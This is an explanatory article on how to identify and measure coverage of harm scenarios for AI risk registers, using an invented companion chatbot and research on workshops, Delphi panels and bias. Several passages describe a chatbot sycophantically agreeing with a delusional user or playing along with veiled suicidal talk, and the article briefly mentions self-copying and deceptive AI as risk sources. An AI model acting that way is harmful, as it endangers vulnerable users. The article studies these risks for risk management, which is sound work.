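# Identifying AI harm scenarios for a risk register, and measuring what the list leaves out

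## Risk registers, harm scenarios and what a gap in coverage means

A risk register is a maintained list of the ways a system could cause harm, with an assessment of each, the controls against it and who is responsible for it. Operators of chemical plants and railways keep such lists, as do governments. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) gives the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which plots threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid of likelihood against impact. Someone has to think of a threat before it can be placed on the grid, and risk managers call this step identification. It is unusually hard for AI systems because one model can do thousands of different things for people its maker never meets.

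One invented example is a companion chatbot that a small company sells to the public by monthly subscription. All 300,000 users have declared that they are adults, but some are teenagers who gave a false age. Many users are lonely, and some are ill or grieving. The chatbot keeps up one persona for each user, talks by text and voice, remembers earlier conversations and messages users who have been silent for a day. It can search the web, make images, set reminders and sell virtual gifts inside the app. People use it on their phones, mostly alone and often at night. The company rents the underlying language model from a large developer, which updates it several times a year. The company adds its own instructions, a memory store and an automatic filter that looks for signs of crisis and passes flagged conversations to a team of six reviewers.

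### From hazard to harm

Harm is damage to people, property, institutions or the environment. A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as a capability, a property or a condition of use. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference between hazard and risk with the ocean, which is a hazard whether or not anyone crosses it. The risk of crossing it is large in a rowboat and small in the liner Queen Elizabeth. The companion chatbot's hazards include its skill at emotional conversation (a capability), its readiness to agree (a property) and the hours users spend alone with it (a condition of use).

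A scenario is a chain of events that leads from a hazard to a specific harm. For example, a user who has stopped taking psychiatric medication tells the chatbot that his colleagues are plotting against him. The chatbot agrees that this sounds likely. The user stops answering his sister, who would have noticed the relapse, and three weeks later he is in hospital. An entry that reads only "manipulation" names a topic but gives no chain of events, so nobody can estimate how likely the harm is or choose a control to prevent it.

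*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes five stages of risk management, adapted from ISO 31000, the general risk guideline of the International Organization for Standardization. Planning sets the scope, the context and the criteria for acceptable risk. Identification, which usually produces the risk register, finds the sources of risk, the events they could lead to, the existing controls and the possible consequences. Analysis estimates likelihood and severity, evaluation compares the estimates with the criteria, and mitigation reduces the risks that exceed them. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that the register record the scope, assumptions and methods of the search, and every later change, so that an outsider can trace how each entry was added.

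ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. The product-safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 has a definition that better fits harm to the public, which is the probability that harm occurs combined with its severity.

### Why an omitted scenario counts as zero

Kaplan and Garrick reduce a risk analysis to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? What are the consequences? Each answer to the first question is a scenario sᵢ, which has a probability pᵢ and a measure of damage xᵢ. The risk is the whole set of these triplets:

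R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They object to reducing the set to probability times consequence, because that treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal. They prefer a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the total probability of the scenarios that cause at least that much.

A scenario that nobody listed has no triplet. It adds nothing to the sum of expected harm, p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ and so on, just as if someone had studied it and found it impossible. On the risk curve, its probability is missing at every level of damage up to the level it would cause, and if it is the worst possible scenario, the curve ends too early. The error carries through the ISO sequence, so the figure compared with the criteria at evaluation is too low. Nobody designs a test for the scenario, pays for a control or takes responsibility for it. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles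 who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If someone had asked him beforehand whether it was risky to reach in for his letters, he would have said no, because he didn't know the snake was there.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop with 22 experts and reach a similar view of AI. Because any modeling effort covers only some scenarios, many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk. Jackson and colleagues consider such figures useful for comparing interventions, but less suitable for showing that a system stays under a safety threshold. Missing scenarios can also distort comparisons, though. Suppose the chatbot company can fund either a spending cap on virtual gifts or a better crisis filter. If its register includes overspending but no scenario in which the filter misses a suicidal user, the comparison will favor the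 spending cap, however carefully the company estimates the listed probabilities.

Kaplan and Garrick took up this problem in answer to critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis of nuclear accidents. The critics argued that an analysis can list only a finite number of the infinitely many possible scenarios, so the danger lies in the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this point about the method but rejected the conclusion that reactors should not be built, because an analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. They added one more entry to the list, s with the subscript N+1, defined as every scenario not otherwise on it. This makes the list logically complete and turns the worry about missing scenarios into the numerical question of what probability to assign to the new entry.

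They answer it with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Here the evidence is that no unlisted scenario has occurred in T years of experience. If such events arrive at a constant average rate of φ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, the 95 percent upper bound on φ is about 3/T. Two years without an unlisted event from the companion chatbot would therefore still be compatible with a rate of 1.5 such events a year.

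The catch-all entry is worth having, if only because it keeps readers from assuming the total is complete. But the evidence behind it is weak. Kaplan and Garrick take the record for "other" to be always zero, since anything that had happened would already be on the list under its own name. That zero partly reflects how events are classified. A company that has had four surprises in two years adds four scenarios to its list and resets the record for "other" to zero, even though those surprises were its best evidence about a fifth. The entry also needs a figure for damage, which can't be estimated from an absence of events, and it gives an engineer nothing to fix.

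### What coverage measures

Coverage is the share of relevant scenarios that a register contains. Coverage by number is the number of relevant scenarios in the register divided by the number of all relevant scenarios. Coverage by harm weights each scenario by its expected harm. Nobody has the full list of relevant scenarios, so the denominator has to be estimated statistically or approximated by the incidents that later occur. But suppose we had the full list for the companion chatbot, and it contained just five scenarios for the coming year. The harm figures are invented and add up to 100.

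| Scenario | Expected harm | In the register? |
|---|---|---|
| The filter misses a veiled mention of suicide, the chatbot plays along, and the user is injured | 60 | No |
| A thief gets into an account and publishes intimate conversations | 15 | Yes |
| A user runs into debt buying gifts for the persona | 10 | Yes |
| The chatbot gives a wrong dose for a medicine, and the user takes it | 10 | Yes |
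| A model update changes the persona overnight, and a dependent user breaks down | 5 | Yes |

The register holds four of the five scenarios, or 80 percent by number, but those four account for 40 percent of the harm. Both percentages depend on choices that someone has to make before counting.

Granularity, or how finely the list divides scenarios, is the easiest of these to overlook. Kaplan and Garrick point out that every scenario is a category. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. Account theft could likewise be split into three entries (a reused password, a lost phone, a dishonest employee) and the wrong dose into two (too much of one drug, or a dangerous mixture). Scenarios can also be merged. The missed suicide risk and the breakdown after an update could both come under "emotional reliance on the chatbot leads to injury or illness", which a lenient reader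 would consider already in the register.

Scope determines which scenarios are relevant. The five above harm only users. If the scope also includes other people, a sixth scenario becomes relevant, in which a user makes fake pictures of a former partner with the image tool. Suppose its expected harm is 10.

| Change to the list | Scenarios covered | By number | By harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 5 | 80% | 40% |
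| Split account theft into three and the wrong dose into two | 7 of 8 | 88% | 40% |
| Split the missed suicide risk into four | 4 of 8 | 50% | 40% |
| Merge the missed suicide risk with the breakdown after an update | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Include harm to people who do not use the product | 4 of 6 | 67% | 36% |

The score by number ranges from 50 to 100 percent across the rows, even though what is known about the chatbot stays the same. Weighting by harm removes the effect of splitting, because the parts of a scenario carry the same total harm as the whole. It does not protect against merging, which hid the worst scenario under a heading that was already ticked. Weighting also requires estimating the harm of scenarios missing from the register, for which there is the least evidence.

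The merged row shows why a register needs a matching rule, a stated test for whether two descriptions are the same scenario. A loose rule might require only the same kind of harm. A stricter rule might require the same hazard, group of people and failed control, so a breakdown after an update would not match a missed suicide warning. A workable convention for granularity is to split an entry only where its parts need different controls, since the register's purpose is to assign controls. Other conventions would also work, but without a stated convention, a coverage figure has no meaning and cannot be compared with another.

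The length of a list is a poor measure of its coverage. Jackson and colleagues note that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large public catalog of AI risks, contains many overlapping entries, so copying a hundred of them into a register would add fewer than a hundred distinct scenarios. Dividing risks more finely also requires more data, and where data are sparse, the added detail can give a false sense of accuracy. Jackson and colleagues know of no objective test for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, which has well-established taxonomies.

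### What the rules ask and what developers do

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply, though signing it is voluntary, according to Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

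Signatories of the Code commit to identifying risks through a structured process and to developing scenarios for each one. They must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for others by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, taking account of incidents and near misses with similar models. They then examine where each risk could come from, using a non-exhaustive list of 37 sources that includes the ability to deceive and the number of end users.

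The Code requires signatories to do what is "appropriate" and lets them decide how many scenarios to write and in how much detail. A thin list can even help a developer, because one condition for treating a new model as no more dangerous than an earlier one is that the developer foresees no materially different scenario. A developer that has foreseen little can meet this condition more easily. Signatories discussed how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation at a taskforce meeting in March 2026, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still found no consensus on which methods would count as the "state of the art" risk modeling that the Code requires.

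The safety chapter applies to models and not to products built on them, so the companion chatbot's seller has no duties under it, though the developer of the rented model may. The Code defines harmful manipulation as targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, which hardly fits the case of one man whose chatbot agrees with him about his colleagues. His case fits better under public mental health, which the Code gives as an example of what signatories should consider.

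Outside such rules, most AI risk management remains voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report counts 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, a document describing how the company plans to manage the risks of its most capable models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that these frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

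*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk identification was 16 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 32 percent. On the search for previously unknown kinds of risk, no company scored above 10 percent, the mark for barely acknowledging the subject. Nine of the 12 tracked between two and four areas of risk, and most gave no reason for leaving others out. Cohere explained that it excluded AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves because research on how likely these are to cause harm is still immature. That may be a fair description of the research, but leaving the risk out of the register treats an unknown likelihood as zero. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios.

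These scores measure companies' public promises, and a company may do more in private or less than it promised. The scores can also go out of date. Anthropic's 26 percent for identification is for version 2.2 of its policy, which version 3 replaced in February 2026.

Ziosi and colleagues also argue that many frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and look less systematically at the setting in which people use it. A developer who applied such a framework to the companion chatbot could examine the model's persuasive skill in detail and still miss the false birth date, the unprompted message at two in the morning, or the six reviewers with a full queue.

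## Expert workshops and the biases that narrow them

Mylius found that developers' safety frameworks mention few ways of finding hazards, and expert workshops are one of them. Workshops are cheap, and six well-informed people can list many hazards in an afternoon. Their list depends heavily on who they are and on what they heard or read before they began to write. Psychologists have measured several of these effects, some since the 1970s, and a facilitator can weaken most of them by changing the order of the workshop's steps.

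### The order of work

The organizer starts by choosing participants. This choice probably matters more than any later step, because no technique will draw out a scenario that nobody in the room knows enough to think of. At the companion chatbot company, the engineers know how the memory store works, one of the six reviewers knows what a flagged conversation looks like, and the person who handles refunds has read the complaints about virtual gifts. A psychiatric nurse, hired for the day, knows how a relapse begins. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, used groups of four to seven people. Smaller groups may produce too narrow a range of ideas, and in larger ones a few dominant speakers keep the others waiting. A company that wants to hear from twenty people should run several groups and merge their lists.

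The facilitator then reads out the scope, the definition of harm and perhaps one sample scenario from a different product. Participants write alone, in silence, for fifteen or twenty minutes. Each note should describe a chain of events. Govers and colleagues told their teams that "mental health" was too vague for a developer to act on, and offered "sycophantic relationships with the companion" as specific enough. That phrase is better, but it still names a hazard without describing what happens to anyone.

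Next, the group pools its notes by going around the table, with each person reading out one note at a time until nobody has any left. The facilitator uses the matching rule to group duplicates, but keeps the original sheets. Suppose six people write 54 notes, which the rule reduces to 31 scenarios, and 19 of these appear on only one sheet. A seventh person would probably have added new scenarios. The overlap between sheets can later help estimate how many scenarios everyone missed, but this information is lost if the group writes on a shared board from the start.

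The group discusses the notes only now, to clarify and extend them. Arguments about whether a scenario is likely belong to the analysis stage. If the group has those arguments here, the most confident speaker can get an entry removed before anyone has estimated anything.

The group then asks what would happen next in each scenario. For example, a model update changes the persona overnight, and hundreds of users write to it in distress. The filter flags many of these conversations, so the six reviewers fall hours behind, and a message from a suicidal user waits in the queue until morning. The engineers may have written down the update and the nurse the suicidal user, but neither would have connected the two without the other.

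Finally, someone should record each scenario, who it could harm, which session produced it and the role of the person who proposed it. The record should also include any notes the group rejected, with the reasons, and the kinds of expertise that were missing. An outsider can then judge whether the register lacks financial scenarios because there are none or because nobody from finance attended.

### Five formats

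Free brainstorming is the most familiar format. Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, set out its rules in *Applied Imagination* (1953). The group produces as many ideas as it can, nobody criticizes them, and people build on each other's ideas. It needs almost no preparation, and one person's remark about refunds can remind another of a user who borrowed money to buy gifts. Its weakness is that only one person can talk at a time.

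The nominal group technique, which Delbecq and Van de Ven developed around 1970, limits discussion in a meeting. Participants start by writing down ideas in silence, when they are a group in name only (hence "nominal"). They then read out their ideas in turn, discuss each one only to clarify it, and vote in private. This gets a contribution from even the quietest person and keeps the meeting from settling on the first topic raised. Voting works better for choosing a project than for building a register, because an unpopular scenario may be dangerous. A register team can use the votes to decide which scenarios to trace first, while keeping the rest on the register.

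In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously instead of meeting. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and the experts revise their answers over two or more further rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation devised the method in the 1950s. It hides rank, gives people time to think and can include experts on several continents, but it takes weeks. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommend it to AI companies, but they class it as a technique for analyzing risks rather than identifying them, because it is mainly used to collect forecasts of how likely something is. To find scenarios with it, the facilitator has to ask an open question in the first round.

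In a premortem, the facilitator asks participants to imagine that the project has already failed and to write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularized the method, has participants write alone for a few minutes and then take turns reading out one reason each. People can criticize a plan that their employer likes because the facilitator has asked them to find fault with it.

In *Back to the Future* (1989), Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain events, and separately varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or uncertain. People who explained a certain outcome gave more reasons, and more of their reasons were specific events. Placing the event in the past made little difference by itself. Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) cites this study for the claim that imagining an event has already occurred makes people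 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The study does not support the claim in that form, because it did not run premortems on real projects or check whether anyone's reasons were correct. Consultants often repeat the figure as a weaker claim, that a premortem yields 30 percent more reasons. In a workshop, "A user has died after talking to our chatbot; write down how it happened" should work better than "could a user die?", and it should matter little whether the imagined death is set in the past or the future.

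The evidence that premortems reduce overconfidence is somewhat better. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people review a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. This effect is useful to a team that thinks its register is finished, but the study doesn't show that premortems find more of the relevant scenarios.

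The Futures Wheel is a workshop format for tracing consequences. Govers and colleagues had teams write "Chatbot companions will become mainstream" in the middle of a board and ask what would happen next. The answers formed the first ring, their consequences the second, and the consequences of those the third. The teams marked each item as good, bad or neutral only after filling in the rings. The method is easy to learn and helps a group consider effects on families, employers and health services as well as on the user.

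The same researchers had outside raters score the results, including those from sessions where participants could consult an AI tool. Risks in the first ring scored 3.69 out of 5 for plausibility and those in the third 3.32. Some decline is to be expected, because each added link in a chain gives readers another reason for doubt. Disappointingly, the outer rings were no more original, with novelty scores of 1.83 out of 3 in the first ring and 1.80 in the third, against 1.79 for free brainstorming. Only three or four teams used each method, so differences between teams could hide a real advantage.

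In the Futures Wheel, a consequence goes into the first ring only if everyone agrees that it is plausible. This rule is meant to keep out irrelevant ideas, but it is a bad fit for a register because it also gives each participant a veto. If the nurse describes how a patient might come to believe that the persona is sending him orders, and an engineer who has never heard of such a thing finds it implausible, the scenario is left out.

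### Waiting to speak and fear of judgment

Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, reviewed 22 experiments that compared the ideas of a talking group with the pooled ideas of the same number of people working alone, counting duplicates once. The people working alone produced more ideas in 18 of the experiments, contrary to Osborn's belief that people would have more ideas together. The four exceptions all used groups of two.

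Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why. One possible cause was production blocking. While one person talks, the others have to wait, and they may forget their ideas, decide that these no longer fit, or rehearse them instead of thinking of new ones. To isolate this effect, the researchers put the four members of a group in separate rooms, with lights that showed when another member was speaking. Participants who had to stay silent until the others had finished produced about as few ideas as people talking face to face, even when they could not hear each other. Participants who saw the same lights but were free to ignore them produced roughly twice as many, about the same as people with no lights. Taking turns was therefore enough to cause most of the loss.

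The countermeasure is to have participants write down their ideas before discussing them. The best evidence comes from *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010), which tested this sequence with groups of four students. Groups whose members worked alone before meeting had more ideas than groups that talked throughout, and their best ideas were better. The tasks concerned new products, not harms, but waiting for a turn to speak should interfere with thinking of either.

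Evaluation apprehension is the fear of what others will think of an idea. When Diehl and Stroebe led participants to expect that others would judge them, output fell in some conditions. But evaluation apprehension and free riding, the tendency to leave the work to others, each explained much less of the gap than blocking did.

These participants were students with nothing at stake. An employee who thinks the crisis filter will miss a suicidal user has a stronger reason to keep quiet when the manager who bought the filter is sitting opposite. The laboratory result therefore probably understates the problem in a company. Anonymous notes and a facilitator from outside the product team are the obvious remedies, but the evidence for them is indirect, because the experiments counted ideas and did not test whether anonymity brings out the scenarios that employees are afraid to name.

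### Gaps that nobody notices

A group that has finished its list will usually read it through and ask whether anything is missing. People are bad at this, even when they know the subject well. In *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), participants saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". They estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. A second group saw the same diagram with three named branches removed. This group did not add the full share of the missing branches to "all other problems", as they would have if they had noticed the gap.

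| Branches removed | Share that "all other problems" should have had | Share that people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 47% | 14% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 61% | 23% |

People raised the figure, but by far too little, and spread most of the missing share over the branches they could still see. Some of this is reasonable, since a person who finds no branch for the ignition may count a bad spark plug as an engine fault, but that can hardly account for a missing battery branch. Experienced car mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions. Psychologists call this omission neglect, in which people attend to the items on a page and have nothing there to remind them of the absent ones.

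Asking participants to consider how complete the diagram was helped only partly. It is safer not to rely on this judgment at all. Before seeing the chatbot's register, an expert reviewer should write their own list of scenarios, then compare the two and count the scenarios the register lacks.

In the same experiments, people judged a problem to be more important when the researchers presented its branch as two separate ones. A team that divides account theft into three entries but leaves the missed suicide warning as one may therefore worry too much about theft, whatever the numbers beside the entries.

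Availability is a related bias that acts earlier, when people search their memories. They judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples, which favors vivid or recent events. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how many Americans die each year from various causes. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases did, although diseases killed roughly fifteen times as many. They overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes and murder and underestimated less dramatic ones such as diabetes. In a workshop held the week after a newspaper story about a teenager and a chatbot, participants are likely to write down that story. Slow harms, such as a widower gradually ceasing to see his friends, are easier to overlook.

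To counter this, the facilitator can give people several starting points for recall. In Empathy Mapping, another format that Govers and colleagues tested, a team picks a particular person and fills in what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels about the product. Each team did this for one person its members could relate to and one they could not. Raters gave the resulting risks 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility, against 3.72 for free brainstorming, and 1.90 out of 3 for novelty, against 1.79. These gains are small and come from few sessions. Participants also liked a function that found real incidents similar to their ideas, but the researchers did not measure whether it widened their lists. It could narrow them, because the incidents people record often depend on news coverage.

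### Forty-five practitioners and a companion chatbot

*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) describes eight workshops in which 45 AI practitioners identified 244 distinct risks of a companion chatbot, a product much like the one in the example. Each session lasted 105 minutes and was meant to resemble the early internal workshops that companies and public bodies commonly hold.

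The researchers call these eight sessions "blank slate", meaning that nobody gave the participants a list of risks, but some participants did have an AI tool. The data come from workshops run by Govers and colleagues, who held 11 sessions on the chatbot, only five of them without an AI tool. At least three of the eight blank slate sessions must therefore have had one, though fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from it.

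The 45 participants were a mixed group by the standards of a technology company. There were 30 women and 15 men, and they included software developers, auditors, psychology researchers and representatives of civil society. But all had university degrees, and 27 worked or studied in computing, AI or data science, compared with six in health and life sciences and three in the humanities and ethics. About half were between 25 and 34, and only one gave an age of 45 or over. All of them used companion chatbots, so they had first-hand knowledge, but the group included no one who had tried such a product and given it up.

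Zhou and colleagues do not count the 244 risks by kind, so their results don't show which kinds came up most or least often. They do publish 20 risks drawn at random from those ranked highest. Six concern technical capability, such as hacking and false information. Eight concern people's dealings with the chatbot, including loneliness, shame and distress when the chatbot changes. The remaining six are effects on society, and four of those concern unclear accountability, the difficulty of legislating or barriers to new companies.

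None of the 20 mentions children, medicines, spending inside the app or a missed sign of suicide. One entry, "physical or mental health harms to individuals or their relationships", would cover most of these under a loose matching rule and none under a strict one. Any of them may appear among the other 224 entries, so the sample can't show that the full list omits them. It does show that many workshop entries are so general that someone would have to do much more work before choosing a control. From reading the notes, not from a count, Govers and colleagues also observed that the risks people identified were more often systemic and long-term than the AI tool's, which mostly concerned what the model could do.

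People with similar training tend to have similar blind spots because they have read the same papers and seen the same failures, so adding a tenth engineer to a workshop may add few new scenarios. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) offers evidence of such blind spots on a larger scale. It extracted about 3,000 distinct risks from the documentation that developers had published with their models, and compared them with risks from the research literature and with recorded incidents. Developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias, and researchers on broader effects on society. Both groups paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common among real incidents. A workshop of developers and researchers would therefore identify a wider range of risks than either group alone, but could still miss fraud, such as a thief using a persona's voice to ask a lonely user for money.

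Work experience also influences what people consider important. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), developers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) ranked the risks of their products. An engineer in banking ranked the difficulty of reproducing an agent's results first, an architect of healthcare systems ranked the loss of human agency first, and an engineer in customer support ranked unauthorized use first. Three people are too few to show whether their industries caused the difference, but a company that invited only one of them to a workshop would start with different worries depending on whom it chose.

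Incentives can narrow a list even when participants know of other risks. Govers and colleagues asked their teams to think as developers employed by the chatbot's maker and to name risks that a development team could realistically address. They also showed the teams how raters would score the results. This was sensible for a study of mitigation. In a real company, the same expectation is usually unspoken, and it discourages people from listing scenarios that have no affordable fix or whose fix would reduce sales. The daily message to users who have gone silent is a likely example, since it probably keeps some of them paying.

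To counter shared training, organizers can recruit people who learned about the product in different ways, including people it affects. The catalog's comparison supports this because different groups overlooked different risks, though it did not test mixed workshops. To counter incentives, the facilitator can say at the start that participants can record a scenario without having a solution, and can give the final decision on deletions to someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch. Both steps take little effort, but they rest more on reasoning than on experiment. Govers and colleagues ran no sessions without their instruction, so its effect on the lists is unknown.

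### When the list comes first

Many facilitators hand out a list of known risks so that participants don't waste time on obvious ones. This can cause anchoring, in which people stay close to the starting point they are given. Jansson and Smith (1991), in *Design Fixation*, gave engineers design problems and showed some of them an example solution with known flaws. Those who saw the example copied more of its features, including the flaws, than those who did not. When designing a spill-proof coffee cup, they copied features that the instructions had forbidden. People take an example as a sign of what sort of answer is wanted, and while it is fresh in memory, they have more trouble thinking of alternatives.

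Zhou and colleagues tested two starting lists for the companion chatbot. They divided 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, into 11 teams. Five teams received a report with risks from the practitioners' workshops. The other six received an equally long list that language models had generated. All the teams then built a Futures Wheel.

| Average number of risks per team | Practitioners' list | AI-generated list |
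|---|---|---|
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Failures and limitations of the AI system | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Effects on the economy, society and environment | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Privacy and security | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The two groups started level but diverged in the outer rings. Teams with the practitioners' list named no failures of the AI system, although their list contained several. With only 11 teams, a few talkative people could account for part of the difference. Still, the experiment suggests that the starting list influences what people find, including the kinds of harm they consider. But every team had a list, so the experiment can't show whether the AI-generated list helped, the practitioners' list hindered, or both held people back compared with having no list.

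A workshop can get the benefit of a list without much of the danger by handing it out late. Participants write their own scenarios first, then use the published list to catch what they forgot. Some participants in workshops run by Govers and colleagues chose this order unprompted and did not want to consult the AI tool until they had run through their own ideas. Research by Girotra and colleagues supports thinking alone before exposure to other people's ideas. A simple experiment is still missing for lists of risks, which would give the same list to some groups at the start and to others halfway through.

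### Ranking a list and generating one

Even a large panel is limited by the list of risks it receives. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, far more than a company is likely to assemble. The study shows what Delphi does well, but also why ranking the risks on a list cannot replace searching for those it omits.

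The experts rated 24 kinds of risk from the classification in the MIT AI Risk Repository. In September 2025, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity for each risk, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was within five years. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. In October and November they saw how others had answered, with anonymous reasons, and could revise their ratings. In total, 214 people completed all three rounds.

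Assuming companies and governments add no new precautions, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Dangerous capabilities of AI systems had the highest probability, at 21.5 percent. Saeri and colleagues caution that experts on a risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Still, the procedure compared many risks on one scale and showed the panel's disagreement, which a workshop can't do.

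No round asked the experts to propose a risk. They could explain their ratings in writing, but an unlisted danger described there would not have become a 25th item for the others to rate. The categories and the severity scale also limited what the panel could express. None of the scale's ten areas of harm covered harm to AI systems, although AI welfare was one of the 24 risks. Experts found that item so hard to rate that the researchers left it out of their main figures. The researchers add that the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason, and that some catastrophic scenarios do not fit neatly into any category.

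For the companion chatbot, the most relevant of the 24 risks is "overreliance and unsafe use". It ranked 20th by severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, defines it to include emotional dependence, misplaced trust in critical situations and weakened social ties. The category would cover the user whose chatbot agrees with him about his colleagues, the one who breaks down after an update, and the one who trusts a wrong dose. These scenarios need different controls, and the rankings do not help the company choose them. The rankings also do not show that the risk is minor for this product, because the panel was judging harm to the whole world.

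The company could still use Delphi to generate scenarios, with a different first round. It would ask twenty outside experts, separately, to describe ways the chatbot could lead to serious harm. In the second round, it would send them the merged descriptions and ask what other scenarios these bring to mind. The experts would begin rating scenarios only in the third round.

The treatment of disagreement would also have to change. For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues counted a result as consensus when at least 90 percent of answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60 percent lay exactly on it. This is a sound test of whether experts agree on a number, but requiring scenarios to pass it before entering a register would defeat most of the purpose of the open round, because a scenario that only one of the twenty experts has seen in practice starts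 with one supporter.

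## Asking the people an AI system affects

If only one of twenty experts has seen a scenario in practice, that expert probably learned of it from a patient, a client or a relative. A company can also ask such people directly. Participatory harm identification means asking people who use a system, work with it or live with its effects how it could cause harm. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a company decides which groups to engage and which impacts to emphasize when it plans a risk assessment, so harms to a group that the planners forget may never reach the register.

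### What people outside the company can see

The companion chatbot's engineers can see how long a conversation lasted, but not that the user had taken two sleeping pills before it began or that her phone lay on the pillow all night. A sixteen-year-old user can tell them whether he entered a false birth date and how many of his classmates did the same.

Users also know their own workarounds. Suppose a man once wrote that he wanted to die, and the filter passed his conversation to a stranger on the review team. He now writes that he is "going on a long trip" instead, and the persona plays along. The filter misses this, so the company's figures wrongly show one crisis fewer.

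Other harms fall on people who have no account. The user data does not include the sister whose brother stops answering her, the teacher whose pupil was up until four in the morning, or the woman whose former partner uses the image tool to make fake pictures of her.

Builders may also overrate their own systems. *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) cites research in which inventors of AI systems were too optimistic about them even when the systems performed rather poorly. For these reasons, affected people probably know of scenarios the company has missed, but there is less evidence that asking them actually produces such scenarios.

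### From recruitment to the register

The company begins by listing the groups its product affects. For each scenario in the register, it can ask who would be hurt, who would notice first and who would have to deal with the consequences. For the chatbot, these questions identify current users, former users, teenagers, relatives, the six reviewers, helpline volunteers and people who appear in users' pictures. Each participant can then name others the company has overlooked.

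Online panels are the quickest way to recruit, but they miss people with poor digital skills. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest face-to-face workshops held with the help of nonprofits. The chatbot company could approach a bereavement group, a school and an association for relatives of people with psychosis.

It should pay participants, since it also pays the psychiatric nurse who comes to its expert workshop. The amount affects who takes part. In another study by the same researchers, a fixed fee at first attracted disproportionately many people from poorer EU countries, so the researchers set quotas for three groups of countries, grouped by average salary.

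The best format depends on what people know and how hard it is to talk about. Someone who has survived a suicide attempt may prefer a private interview to a group. Written stories suit people who want time to think, and writers don't lose ideas while waiting for a turn to speak. A group discussion works better when participants need to learn about the technology first or want to question each other.

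Someone then has to turn each person's story into register entries. Suppose the sister says that she wrote to the company when her brother's delusions returned, and that customer support replied that it could only discuss an account with its owner. The register already includes a chatbot that agrees with a deluded user. Her story adds a scenario in which a relative warns the company, the company has no way to act on the warning, and the conversations continue for another three weeks. This scenario needs a different control, so it deserves its own entry, which should cite her original words.

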